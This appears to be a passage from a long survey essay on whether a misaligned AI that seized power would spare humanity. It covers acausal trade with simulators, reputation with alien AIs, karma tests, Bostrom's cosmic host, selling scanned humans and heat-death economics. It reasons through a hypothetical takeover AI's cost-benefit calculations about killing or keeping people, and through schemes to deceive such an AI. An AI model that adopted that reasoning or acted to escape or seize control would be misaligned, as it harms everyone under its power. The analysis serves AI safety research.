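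Matolcsi replies that no civilisation has to reward every goal an AI might have. Each can pick one at random from the goals that failed civilisations would actually give their AIs, and reward only that one. If a goal turns up in one failed world in 10³⁰, it is also rewarded in one successful world in 10³⁰, so the bargain is as good as before. This assumes either that there are enough worlds for the proportions to hold or that the AI is willing to reason in terms of possible worlds.

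The successful worlds might still decline to give the AI its reward. Matolcsi concedes that his trade is a bad deal for anyone who only wants as much happiness as possible, because it gives up 10 planets to save one. Soares thinks one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Matolcsi replies that many people care much more about their families' survival than about a few distant planets, and that a small group of them could provide the reward from their own resources.

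### Whether anyone can make the promise

Wei Dai, who proposed an early version of logical decision theory, objected in the comments that nobody today can bind people in the far future. He compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend any fortune he makes on comic books and action figures. As an adult, he will ignore the vow unless he still thinks it's a good idea. An AI that understood this would have to guess what future humans will want rather than rely on promises made now.

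Matolcsi answered that a rich adult might well honour a childhood vow to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. Dai didn't think the comparison held. Money matters less to people as they get richer, partly because they run out of good ways to use it, but future people who wanted as much happiness as possible would always have a use for another galaxy, and one hundred-millionth of the reachable universe is about 200 galaxies.

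Another commenter pointed out that the AI doesn't need certainty. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that future humans will keep the promise, an offer of 10 planets is worth 5, which is still more than the one it gives up. Doubt matters more when few worlds solve alignment, because the worlds that keep the promise already have to give up a larger share of what they have. If only one world in a million succeeds and half of those refuse, the others have to give up 0.2 per cent of their galaxies instead of 0.1 per cent.

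Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worried in the same thread that people might bind themselves to such a promise. Acausal trade could expose them to blackmail by agents they don't yet understand, he thought, and being bound would make it harder to back out. He advised Matolcsi to commit only to thinking the argument through after humanity has a safe superintelligence, and to act on it then if it still seems good. Matolcsi feared that once his own family was safe, he would think it through and decide to keep the planets.

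He settled on a weaker promise. If humanity succeeds and he is alive to see it, he will remember how frightening the earlier period was. He will then argue for something like the scheme and spend a significant part of his resources on it, unless someone has found a serious new objection. This gives an AI some evidence, but no guarantee, of what one person would do.

### Counter-simulations and rival bidders

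Lucius Bushnaq, an AI researcher, argued in a comment on the proposal that a misaligned AI that takes over could also run simulations, to reassure its younger self that it is probably not in a human one. Suppose that humanity keeps control in one world out of 100 and then runs a thousand simulated takeovers. If nobody else runs any, 1,000 of the 1,099 AIs that have just taken over, or 91 per cent, are in human simulations. If the AIs that win in the other 99 worlds run a thousand each, the figure falls to 1 per cent. Their simulations could be crude, as long as they fooled a young AI.

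Bushnaq doubts that this arms race would happen. He expects the outcome to resemble an ordinary negotiation, in which the weaker side gets a share roughly in proportion to its chance of winning. If humanity's chance is tiny, its share might keep people alive for a billion years or for only one year, and he sees no particular reason to expect either.

The counter-simulations would work on an AI that based its choice on how likely it was to be in each kind of world. They wouldn't affect a logical reasoner that counts real planets, because it has nothing to gain or lose from a simulation with no real reward attached. To change that AI's choice, a rival would have to offer it more real resources than humanity does. Matolcsi thinks few would, because humans may give up many planets to save one particular planet, whereas a paperclip maximiser has no reason to care about Earth more than any other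 planet. Greenblatt adds in his reply to Bushnaq that one hundred-millionth of all resources should be enough, and that evolved species might control half of all resources and be willing to give up that much.

Matolcsi acknowledges that an AI that wants to survive might instead conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times over and grant every copy a long life. He doesn't know whether it would prefer this to giving power back to humans, but still expects it to spare people because doing so takes few resources.

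Another commenter asked why the AI should listen to human civilisations rather than others. Other animals, such as crocodiles' relatives in the Triassic, might have evolved into technological species in many more worlds than humans did, and so have more to offer. The same commenter suggested that Matolcsi's reasoning should already make people kinder to crows, in case the descendants of crows are watching. Matolcsi thinks humans have a stronger motive than these rivals, because some people in the worlds where humans won might remember fearing that an AI would kill their families, whereas crows never hoped that primates would treat them well if primates came to dominate.

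### How much the surviving worlds could pay

The most detailed dispute in the discussion was about p, the fraction of worlds that solve alignment. Many participants assume the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits into a branch for each possible outcome of a quantum event, weighted by the probability of that outcome. If humanity fails to solve alignment in our branch, the people who might reward an AI for sparing us live in branches where events went differently.

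Soares warns against confusing the weight of the branches in which humanity succeeds with a person's own uncertainty. Someone may give humanity a 20 per cent chance of success because they don't know how hard alignment is. If alignment is in fact far beyond us, humanity fails in nearly every branch that starts from today, and far fewer than 20 per cent of branches will have survivors who can reward the AI. If success would take 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, the survivors could barely buy one star for each failed branch, even if they gave up everything they own.

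Branches that split off long ago are more likely to have succeeded. But Soares expects the people in them to care less about us in particular, and to have many more failed civilisations to consider. The people who would care most about us are those who were the same people as us until very recently, but he thinks nearly all of their branches fail too.

Matolcsi replied that those rewarding the AI could come from a branch that separated 200 years ago, as long as they were similar enough for his own writing to be evidence of what they would do. He also found odds as low as 2⁻⁷⁵ hard to reconcile with working on AI safety at all. He argued that Soares's birth depended on quantum chance, so if 50 years of such chances could change the odds of success by no more than 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's career could hardly matter and he would do more good by buying malaria nets.

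Greenblatt turned this into a rough estimate, assuming that Soares is 35 and that the risk of an AI takeover would be one ten-billionth higher if Soares had never been born. A single quantum event around the time of his conception could have determined whether he was born. That change in risk is more than a trillion times as large as 2⁻⁷⁵, so branches that split off 35 years ago should have a much better chance of avoiding a takeover than that figure suggests. For a split ten years ago, Greenblatt imagines a chance event that spares Soares a week's illness. On the same assumptions, the extra week of work would improve the odds by about one part in ten trillion.

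Soares agreed that 75 coincidences would very probably be enough to save humanity if they could start 50 years ago, because they could change who was born. His best guess was that worlds that are already doomed would now need more than 75, but he said he hadn't thought about it in detail. He had chosen 2⁻⁷⁵ because it is the point at which survivors can no longer buy a star, not as an estimate of humanity's chances. He also thought it reasonable to act as though one's choices mattered, even if the laws of physics had already settled the outcome.

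Greenblatt and Matolcsi seem to have the stronger argument about branches that separated decades ago, but that doesn't mean the successful branches could offer enough. If only one branch in ten billion succeeded, its people would have two galaxies to offer for each failed branch. That would make up for a month's delay, which loses about a third of a galaxy, but not for the 20 galaxies in the table.

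Matolcsi suggests ways to make low odds matter less. Successful humans could simulate societies more reckless than their own, so that an AI in a hopeless-looking world would suspect that more careful societies existed elsewhere. They could also simulate universes smaller than theirs, which would lead the AI to suspect that its simulators were rich. He also considers interfering with a simulated AI's reasoning to make it underestimate humanity's chances, so that no real AI could fully trust its own estimate of those chances, though he isn't sure this would be ethical.

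### Pooling the risk with other civilisations

If human survivors are too few, other species might help. Greenblatt proposed a kind of insurance in which civilisations agree, before they know whether they will control their AIs, that those that succeed will pay to rescue the rest. In his example, three inhabited planets each have an independent 50 per cent risk of an AI takeover, and their inhabitants would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. If one planet's payment is enough to save the others, everyone survives unless all three fail, so each planet's risk of extinction falls from 1/2 to 1/8.

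A civilisation that has already succeeded would keep more resources by withholding the reward. Greenblatt answers that a logical reasoner keeps to the policy it would have wanted before it knew how things would turn out. Civilisations on different planets don't need a formal agreement, provided each can predict that the others reason this way.

Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large throat tumour who wants to join a health insurance pool. The healthy members might give him charity, but they wouldn't insure him at their own rates. Greenblatt replied that people would have wanted to join at age ten, before anyone had started smoking. Soares thinks competent civilisations would see the difference quite early and would be suspicious of a contract that seemed attractive only to those who hadn't thought hard about it. He thinks they would also have better uses for their resources,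 such as insuring themselves against an AI launched by a small group of rebels in their own society.

Greenblatt would include in the pool only civilisations that look about as competent as ours, and he doesn't think it depends on tricking anyone into joining. Even if alignment turned out to be very hard, he expects that more than one in a thousand of them would succeed. If each of those contributed a thousandth of its resources, the pool would hold a millionth of the total, which is a thousand times the billionth that he thinks preserving a planet might take.

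The weakest assumption in his three-planet example is that the planets' outcomes are independent. If alignment is equally hard for everyone, civilisations will tend to fail together. In the extreme case, all three planets succeed or all three fail, and the insurance saves nobody. A May 2025 post on the forum LessWrong raised the question of whether civilisations should randomise their choices, given that one survivor could rescue others. Randomising would help only if some of those choices could lead to success.

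Soares also questioned what the policy would provide, since the insurers might need fewer resources to recreate the dead in their own simulations than to reward a distant AI for not killing them. People who hoped to go on living on Earth might not consider that a rescue.

### What Soares conceded

After a long exchange of comments, Matolcsi proposed a bet with Soares on which of them a panel of judges would find more convincing. They never placed the bet, because while they were settling the terms in private, Matolcsi persuaded Soares that part of Soares's case was wrong. Soares then explained what he had changed his mind about.

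He had argued that simulators would waste nearly all their payments. Physics produces only certain civilisations, and outsiders trying to guess which ones would spread their guesses over an enormous number that never existed. He pictured the real civilisations as thin, wiggly curves drawn on a disc, where it is hard to pick a point that lies on a curve. If the guesses were too wide by 50 bits, only one in 2⁵⁰ would be right. Even if a billionth of the branches succeeded, those branches could then no longer buy a star for each failed one.

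Soares conceded that the simulators needn't be so inaccurate, since they could sample a species in their own part of the universe that had evolved naturally and was about to release a misaligned AI. He also conceded that the trade still works even when their guesses are inaccurate. If the simulations are convincing, and the simulated AIs' goals don't differ from those of real ones in any way they could predict, then AIs as a group end up controlling more by accepting, so each one should accept. He called his earlier argument on this point "straightforwardly incorrect".

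Soares denied that simulations were essential to the plan. Suppose the simulators hide and later give an AI two stars because it gave one to its makers. They could instead introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star and give the makers the other. Everyone would end up with the same number of stars either way. Soares therefore described the arrangement as a sale to local aliens, which would work as long as AIs expected such buyers and kept copies of their makers to sell.

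An AI that expects to sell its makers may need only to scan their brains, and the buyers would decide what happens to the scans. Soares thinks some aliens might buy people to treat them well, but others would have their own purposes, so he expects the result to be strange rather than pleasant. He accepted that the proportion of aliens acting under something like an insurance contract was "not vanishingly small", though his earlier arguments had implied that it was. He didn't withdraw his objection to threats, or agree that humans could trick an AI into sparing them.

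A reader questioned the concession, arguing that an ideal reasoner would notice that physics could produce its world and that no simulator had happened to guess it. Soares agreed that this made a superintelligence hard to fool but thought it mattered little, since aliens could still use real planets. Matolcsi would also keep ordinary simulations, because without them an AI that explored its surroundings and found no aliens to sell to could conclude that there was nobody to reward it.

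### Other ways the offer could fail

The AI might want something that decent people would refuse to give it. Having learned from human writing, it might have strong preferences about what happens to people or other conscious beings, and devoting 10 planets to satisfying those preferences could be an atrocity. Matolcsi would look for a compromise. For example, he might offer an AI that loved hunting foxes 30 planets stocked with unconscious robot foxes. Some goals would not allow a compromise, and an AI that knew it had such a goal would have no reason to cooperate.

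Matolcsi's ethical rules forbid simulators to create an AI that could never be glad to exist, so an AI in that condition could infer that it wasn't in one of the simulations he proposes and was free to kill everyone. He thinks such an AI is unlikely and would rather accept the risk than break the rule.

The AI might also dismiss the argument, as many shrewd people would, and refuse to give up a real planet for simulators it has never seen. One commenter suspects that the idea comes from projecting human confusion about simulations onto a machine that won't share it. Matolcsi takes this possibility seriously. He doubts that an AI unable to follow such reasoning could carry out a takeover, but people who are very good at politics can be uninterested in philosophy.

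The offer would also do little to limit killing during the takeover, because winning would matter far more to the AI than a few planets. Matolcsi thinks the AI would have no reason to attack Papua New Guinea but might well attack the United States.

### Why the trade cannot replace alignment

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accepts that arguments of this type can work but describes such trade as a "potential multiplier on our success". Worlds that solve alignment can use some of their resources to rescue worlds that don't, so improving the odds of solving it increases the resources available for rescue. If no world solves it, none can offer the trade. In Habryka's view, trade doesn't change which outcomes people should work towards and gives them little reason to act differently today.

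He is also unsure he would want to use resources this way. A successful civilisation could recreate Earth in its own universe, which might be easier than rewarding an AI for preserving it in another. Like Soares, he thinks the danger of a rival AI counts heavily against leaving people alive.

Matolcsi draws the stronger conclusion that the argument is a good reason to stop saying there is a more than 80 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill literally everyone. Habryka objects that anyone could win any argument by promising to run simulations. For example, someone who wanted AI progress to be slow could promise to simulate many Earths on which it was slow, and then claim that we probably live on one of them. Greenblatt answers that the trade is different because it could change what an AI does in base reality, and so save people who would otherwise die there.

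Greenblatt also sees an exception to the rule that trade only multiplies humanity's own success. Even if species like ours always fail at alignment, more competent aliens might succeed and reward an AI for sparing some of us. He thinks depending on this would be even worse. Habryka doubts the aliens would offer the reward, though he says he hasn't thought about it very hard.

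## Fear of a more powerful agent elsewhere

An AI that is certain its world is real may still have to deal with other civilisations and their superintelligences, some of which may be older or stronger than it is. It might spare humanity because others might punish or distrust an AI that killed its makers. It might also follow a general rule of treating weaker beings as it hopes stronger ones will treat it. Or it might keep humans, or records of their minds, to sell to aliens who care about them.

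### The AI's reputation

The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues have proposed that some civilisations expand quickly through space, and that we see none because they are rare and the light from their expansion has not reached us yet. If so, humanity is early, and an AI from Earth should expect to meet such civilisations, perhaps within hundreds of millions of years. Some may have AIs that still serve their makers. These AIs might regard an AI that killed its own makers as dangerous, and attack it or refuse to trade with it. In proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious AI* (2021), Turchin similarly predicts that alien AIs would judge an AI from Earth by how it behaved before they met.

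This argument can persuade a causal reasoner, since the AI's behaviour would cause the aliens' reaction. Suppose the AI sees a 10 per cent chance of meeting another civilisation, and a 10 per cent chance that sparing humanity would then improve how that civilisation treats it. Sparing humanity therefore has a 1 per cent chance of benefiting the AI. If sparing humanity means giving up a billionth of the resources the AI could reach, the AI does better by doing so as long as the improved treatment is worth more than a ten-millionth of those resources, or about 2,000 galaxies. A border dispute between two such large civilisations could easily involve more galaxies than that.

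Assadi makes a related argument about AIs on Earth in *The case for AI property rights*. If a group of AIs violently took humans' property, each of them would have to worry about being the next target. He compares humans to the people of Alaska, who have about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could take away Alaskans' rights by amending the constitution, and would easily win a civil war, but they leave Alaska alone.

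Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of the online supplement to their book, that nobody thinks a man is a thief because he takes eggs from a hen in his barn. An AI could likewise rob humans and still keep its promises to other AIs. The other AIs might not have to guess whether it would keep them, because they might be able to inspect its mind, or build a third AI that both sides trusted to represent them. Humans couldn't take part in such arrangements, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, they apply this argument to aliens, saying that superintelligences deal with each other "not for honor but for their own verifiable benefit".

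An AI could even design itself to exploit this difference. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares imagines an AI that adds a part to its mind that a superintelligence can understand but humans can't, then cooperates only with those who understand that part. He doubts that alien superintelligences would object, but accepts that an AI might treat humans well if most of the agents it expected to meet, weighted by wealth, would punish it for doing otherwise. However, he was discussing an AI that would have to give up half of everything it could reach. Leaving Earth alone would mean giving up much less, so far fewer offended aliens could be enough to persuade it.

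Strangers may also find it harder to inspect each other's minds. An AI that opened its mind to an alien would reveal its weaknesses, and a more advanced alien might show it a convincing fake in return. Each might prefer to judge the other by its past behavior. Sparing humans would be only weak evidence that an AI was trustworthy, because even a treacherous AI might give up a billionth of its resources to look that way. Killing them might still count against it, since that would show it was unwilling to give up even that much.

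An AI that cares only about its reputation just needs humans to look well treated. A commenter on *An appeal to AI superintelligence* worried that such arguments might reduce the risk of extinction by increasing the risk of enormous suffering, because they don't clearly give the AI a reason to make people's lives worth living.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that an alien might, for some reason, be upset if the AI did not kill humans, which is the many-gods objection again. As with simulators, aliens have a more obvious motive for wanting an AI's makers spared than killed, though some might want humans dead for fear that humans would build a second, more hostile AI. Most aliens might not care either way.

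### Who could see what happened

Other civilisations can react to an AI's takeover only if they find out about it, and the news can't travel faster than light. The AI's own probes would follow close behind the news. The rough times below ignore the expansion of the universe.

| Where the observer is | When light from the takeover arrives | When probes at 90 per cent of light speed arrive | When probes at 99 per cent of light speed arrive |
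|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest star, 4.2 light-years away | After 4.2 years | 6 months later | 15 days later |
| The Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away | After 2.5 million years | 280,000 years later | 25,000 years later |
| 100 million light-years away | After 100 million years | 11 million years later | 1 million years later |

The last row gives the shortest distance at which Matolcsi expects to find another expanding civilisation. A telescope would have to be nearly 400 times as wide as the distance between the Earth and the Sun to make out something as large as a city on Earth from there in visible light. An advanced civilisation might build an array of that size, but the AI could block the view with its solar collectors. Aliens would therefore probably learn what had happened to humanity from the AI or by visiting Earth. If two civilisations 100 million light-years apart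 expanded at the same time and met halfway, the AI would have had about 50 million years to prepare its story.

A superintelligence might have less time if aliens were already hiding near Earth. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* raises this possibility, but adds that they probably wouldn't let humans create a paperclip maximiser that could consume the galaxy. They might stop it peacefully or destroy everyone. An AI that had taken over without interference would therefore have some evidence that no aliens were watching.

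The same post proposes sending a radio message that asks aliens to treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well, and promises that humans will do the same for the aliens' AIs. It suggests aiming at Andromeda because the AI would have to wait about five million years for a signal to travel there and back before it could conclude that nobody was there. Even if no one received the message, a future AI might learn about it in training and take aliens more seriously.

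Readers doubted that the plan was practical. One asked how large a receiver the aliens would need if humans spent $50 million on transmission, and whether anyone had tested physicists' ability to decode a message in the artificial language the post suggests. A supporter replied that advanced civilisations would have larger receivers, but gave no calculation. Humans also could not keep their side of the promise if they had lost control to an AI. An AI could learn from the message what humans want from aliens, but little about whether aliens would agree.

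### Treating the weak as one hopes to be treated

An AI might spare weaker beings, even when unobserved, if it thought that stronger agents would follow the same rule. The blogger Scott Alexander explored this idea in his story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, which he wrote about five years before reposting it in 2017. In the story, an alien AI wakes up more than two billion years ago, wanting only to maximise a quantity called A. It reasons that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence, and that a rival even a few days older would be unbeatable. It plans to build weapons terrible enough to make this rival offer it terms. To save time, it simulates the rival and starts negotiating immediately.

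The simulated rival, which calls itself Older Brother, is frightened too, because even the oldest superintelligence could not have known it was the oldest when it woke up. Older Brother describes two equally advanced civilisations at stars a thousand light-years apart. An AI that wakes up at one star can't tell whether the other has produced an AI in the last thousand years. Both AIs would be safer if they followed a rule that the stronger protects the weaker's interests when this isn't too inconvenient. They might combine their goals, or the stronger might leave the weaker its own star system.

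Suppose each AI has an even chance of being the stronger, and that without the rule the stronger takes both systems. An AI that needs only one system to finish its task raises its chance of success from 50 to 100 per cent by agreeing to the rule. A paperclip maximiser expects one system's worth of paperclips either way, so it gains only if the agreement prevents a war that would use up resources. One reader of the story objected that such an AI would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of a universe full of paperclips to a certainty of half a universe.

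Older Brother then asks other AIs not to destroy the civilisation that will create it, and threatens to destroy any AI that has not promised this. Another reader thought an existing AI would be better off making peace with other AIs and conquering species that had not built one yet, like companies colluding to keep out new competitors. An AI that reasons logically might answer that older AIs only allowed it to come into existence because they didn't think like that. But it might also refuse to give in to Older Brother's threat, and an AI that had conquered many young civilisations might be too powerful for anyone to punish.

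Even if every superintelligence kept this promise, the promise would mainly protect civilisations from foreign AIs until they had built their own. An AI from Earth that killed its makers would not prevent its own creation. It might prevent the creation of a second AI, but stopping humans from building a rival is one of its reasons for killing them.

Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the premise that an older superintelligence would be unbeatable. They think there is almost surely a limit to the technology this universe can support, and that a superintelligence would probably reach it quickly compared with the time it takes to travel between galaxies. AIs that met in space would then be fairly evenly matched. Suppose two AIs start a billion light-years apart, one 100 million years before the other, and both expand at nearly the speed of light. Ignoring cosmic expansion, the older one's territory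 has a radius of 550 million light-years when they meet, and the younger one's 450 million. The older AI controls only about 1.8 times as much space, whereas the same head start would have been decisive if they had started in the same galaxy.

A weaker AI might also be able to protect itself. One reader of Alexander's story suggested that if attacking is much easier than defending, an AI that could ruin 99 per cent of its rival's star systems might get half of everything in a settlement. Such an AI wouldn't need a rule about mercy to the weak, but humans would have no comparable weapons.

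Alexander extended the idea to other universes in *The Hour I First Believed*, which he published on April Fools' Day, partly so that he could say he was only kidding. He supposes that superintelligences in different universes predict one another and merge their goals by acausal trade. If one wants paperclips and has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war against another that wants thumbtacks, both might adopt a 60–40 mixture of the two goals. He suggests that the stronger members of the pact might give weaker ones a larger share than their strength would get them.

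Alexander's argument starts from a bet with God, who always predicts people correctly. God tosses a coin and asks you for $5 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you money, but before the toss a policy of paying is worth $499,997.50 on average. In the same way, an AI that turns out to be strong might help the weak because it would have wanted help if it had turned out to be weak. If the pact counted everyone's goals equally, it would come close to the utilitarian view that one should maximise everyone's total good. Alexander thinks it would care about humans as well, partly because they might one day build a superintelligence that joins the pact and asks the others to have treated its makers kindly.

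The bet depends on God being able to predict what you would have done. A strong superintelligence has a similar reason to help a weak one that would have helped it in return. It has no such reason to help humans who can't predict it or reliably keep a bargain with it. Superintelligences could agree to protect only each other, and an AI from Earth would be just as safe under that agreement without sparing any humans.

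In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin proposes a wider agreement, a "great universal deal" that includes humans, aliens, simulators and the AI's own later versions. proto.life reports that he compares it to a family, in which parents care for their children and the children later care for theirs. The comparison depends on affection, which an indifferent AI lacks. An AI that feared its successors could try to give them its goals instead of relying on their kindness.

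### Karma tests

An April 2025 forum post, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, returns to simulations to try to make the rule apply to every weaker agent. Testers would simulate a world and edit its inhabitants' thoughts so that mathematics and logic seemed different. The most powerful inhabitants would then believe that nobody stronger could exist.

In the post's example, a group of old women have mastered magic and believe they can prove that magic must exist. The testers watch how they treat the poor and weak. If the women are kind, the testers reveal themselves and give them resources in the real world. If the women are cruel, they become ordinary citizens without a reward. The testers don't punish them, because the testers might be in a karma test themselves.

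An AI could then never completely rule out a stronger observer, even if all its reasoning showed there wasn't one. The writer thinks this remote possibility would be enough for an AI to use 0.0000001 per cent of the universe to be kind to humans. That is about 20 galaxies, the same as the upper end of Greenblatt's estimate for preserving Earth.

Human attempts at such tests would tell an AI little about how common the tests are elsewhere. One reader objected that a powerful civilisation that had solved alignment would have no reason to run them. The writer answered that any group afraid of losing a conflict completely might want to, and that some people value divine justice for its own sake.

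Matolcsi asked how the AI would know whom it should treat kindly. The testers might care about octopuses, or be crystal people who want nobody to break rocks, or want the AI to create new beings instead of preserving existing ones. The writer replied that an AI could be kind to all weaker agents, since the reachable universe has room for them. Matolcsi thought this room would run out if the AI interpreted "agent" and "existing" loosely enough. An AI that doubted logic itself would also have no reliable way to judge whether the testers were likely to want kindness to existing agents. He agreed that such trades might eventually be worth attempting, but thought there was a decent chance they would not work at all.

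His objection seems decisive for now. The karma test requires an AI both to doubt its own reasoning and to infer what unseen testers would reward, but the more completely it doubts its reasoning, the less it can infer about them.

### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft outline, Bostrom (2024) considers whether powerful agents might already have norms that a new superintelligence should follow. The cosmic host is his term for the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence. Its members might be galaxy-spanning civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods.

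Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are many ways one could. If we are in a simulation, there is at least one simulator. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some physical theories predict other universes, and a powerful god would also count. But he thinks other civilisations in the part of the universe we can observe are far from certain, and arguably not even likely. So even if he is right that there is a host, an AI from Earth might never meet any of its members.

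A host could still use acausal trade to influence places it can't reach. For example, a distant member might make paperclips in its own territory only if it predicts that an AI from Earth will follow the host's norms.

The host's members may have no common norms and work at cross-purposes, or they may develop norms by converging on similar values or by predicting one another and coordinating. If there are norms, Bostrom expects a good cosmic citizen to cooperate, respect the host's preferences and avoid pushing its own goals too hard, though it might be free to use some of its resources as it liked. He mainly discusses what kind of superintelligence humans should build, but he thinks any superintelligence would probably follow such norms when that served its interests. It would follow them for moral reasons only if it had moral motives.

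Bostrom leaves the content of these norms almost entirely open. Influence over them might depend, for example, on the number of civilisations or on how much energy each one controls. The host might care about the welfare of people on Earth, but Bostrom does not propose a norm against killing one's makers.

He even describes a host that might prefer humanity to lose control. If most of its members were misaligned AIs, and failed alignment usually produced the same goal, they might welcome another AI with that goal. If failed alignment instead produced competing AIs that wanted a lot of resources, the host might want humans to solve alignment, because human goals seem easier to satisfy.

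Bostrom gives good reasons to think that powerful agents exist somewhere, but they are much weaker reasons for an AI to expect that those agents want humans spared, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. An AI unsure of the host's norms might try to be generally cooperative, but it could cooperate with the host without counting humans as members.

### Selling humans or their minds

The sale to aliens that Soares accepted in his discussion with Matolcsi needs neither a good reputation nor a shared norm. In his earlier *Decision theory* post, Soares suggested that an AI might scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later met a civilisation willing to buy the scans. Friendly aliens might pay in paperclips and then give the stored people a small part of their territory to live in.

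This reason for keeping humans holds up best against Yudkowsky and Soares's replies. Evenly matched AIs have more reason to trade than to fight. The AI benefits directly, so honour doesn't matter. Aliens who object to humans being spared would have to outbid the friendly buyers. The AI can show buyers what it is selling when they meet, so nobody has to watch Earth from a distance. It might invent fake humans, but mind inspection, which also makes reputation less important, would help buyers detect the fraud.

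The sale still depends on what aliens want. They could create happy beings in their own territory without paying anyone, so only buyers who cared about rescuing these particular people would have reason to make an offer. Soares thinks there may be friendly aliens with so many resources that they would make one. He describes this as relying on their competence and compassion after humans have lost everything else.

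Aliens would also have to offer more for living people on Earth than for scans, or the AI would choose whichever took fewer resources to keep. If the AI saw a 10 per cent chance of meeting such aliens, and leaving Earth alone meant giving up 20 galaxies, the aliens would have to offer an extra 200 galaxies for people who had never been killed. If leaving Earth alone meant only a month's delay, they would have to offer about three extra galaxies. A space station that used 125 cubic metres of material for each of eight billion people would take 1,000 cubic kilometres, roughly a billionth of the Earth's volume. So even if the aliens insisted on living humans, the AI might keep people on a station like this instead of preserving the Earth.

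A young AI could find it difficult to scan eight billion brains, so it might preserve the bodies and scan them later. Either way, people could spend tens of millions of years in storage before anyone could buy them. Readers of *The Hour I First Believed* disagreed about whether a revived copy would be the same person. One argued that a mind consists of information, so a copy is as much the same person as one's future self is. Another thought that identity depends on an unbroken stream of experience. On the second view, the AI would have spared no one, because a sale would give new people the memories of those who had died.

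## Heat death and the limits of time and energy

Even a superintelligence that had no rivals and was certain nobody was watching it would eventually run out of usable energy. This might benefit humans, for example because conquering the universe might seem pointless, or because heat death is so distant that the AI might lose little by leaving Earth alone. Few writers have worked out what heat death would mean for the treatment of humans, so some of these arguments are reconstructions of what a defender could say.

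### How usable energy runs out

Energy can do work only while it is unevenly spread. Sunlight can power a computer because the Sun is much hotter than the space around it, and the computer can shed its waste heat into the cold. Once everything within reach is at the same temperature, the energy still exists but nothing can use it. Entropy measures how far this evening-out has gone. In an isolated system it tends to increase, and heat death is the state in which it can increase no further.

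*A Dying Universe* divides the future into eras by which objects remain and where energy comes from. Stars supply most of the energy at first, then the slow decay of protons inside dead stars (if protons decay), and finally evaporating black holes. Meanwhile, expansion carries distant matter out of reach. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman) and *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) give rough dates for this.

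| Time from now | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 5 billion years | The Sun runs out of hydrogen in its core and destroys the Earth or makes it uninhabitable |
| 100 to 150 billion years | Expansion isolates our local group of galaxies from the others |
| 1.4 trillion years | The background radiation left over from the Big Bang stops getting colder |
| 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) years | The last ordinary stars burn out |
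| 10³⁷ years | Dead stars have decayed, leaving black holes |
| 10¹⁰⁰ years | The black holes have evaporated |

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation could make its energy last for ever by hibernating for longer and longer periods. Krauss and Starkman reply that it would need an alarm clock that never failed, and that even the clock would use some power. They conclude that any civilisation can collect only finite energy and have only finite conscious experience, however the universe expands. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson answered that his scheme could still work with analogue rather than digital computers, but accepted that it fails if the expansion keeps accelerating.

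Heat death is not certain either. Recent measurements by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a survey of galaxies, suggest that the dark energy driving the universe's accelerating expansion may be weakening. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) describes three possible outcomes. Dark energy might regain its strength and tear everything apart in a Big Rip, fade almost to nothing while the universe keeps expanding, or turn negative and make the universe collapse in a Big Crunch. In *The Lifespan of our Universe*, Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) fit one model to the data and find that the universe would collapse at an age of 33 billion years, about 19 billion years from now. An AI in that universe would have a much shorter future than one facing heat death.

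### Whether it pays to wait for a colder universe

Landauer's limit, which Vazza used to argue against simulations, depends on temperature. The minimum energy for erasing one bit is

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of the background radiation today, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. The colder computer needs a hundredth of the energy, so the same fuel lets it erase a hundred times as many bits.

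In principle, a computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, meaning that it could run every step backwards. But it still has to correct errors and clear memory for reuse, and both use up energy.

Sandberg and colleagues used this to suggest why we see no aliens. As the universe expands, the background radiation cools towards a final temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, at which a joule would erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does now. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible might therefore collect its raw materials early and then sleep for a trillion years. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the animals that sleep through hot summers. By their figures, converting the Earth's mass to energy and using it at that final temperature would erase about a hundred times as many bits as doing the same with the whole observable universe today.

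The sleepers would start computing by the time the temperature stopped falling, because waiting longer would gain them nothing. They might wake sooner, after about 270 billion years, when quantum effects would replace heat as the main source of errors.

Hanson and the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel dispute the thermodynamics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They point out that a computer doesn't have to dump its entropy into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of objects at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot object and a cooler one can power the erasures and put the entropy into the cooler object, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the two objects were from equilibrium to begin with, so a civilisation could do this at any time and would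 gain nothing by waiting.

Waiting pays only once a civilisation has controlled and used up all the matter it can reach, so that everything it owns is at one temperature. It can then get work only from the difference between its own temperature, T₁, and that of the background, T₂. The number of bits it can erase is proportional to

T₁/T₂ − 1 − ln(T₁/T₂).

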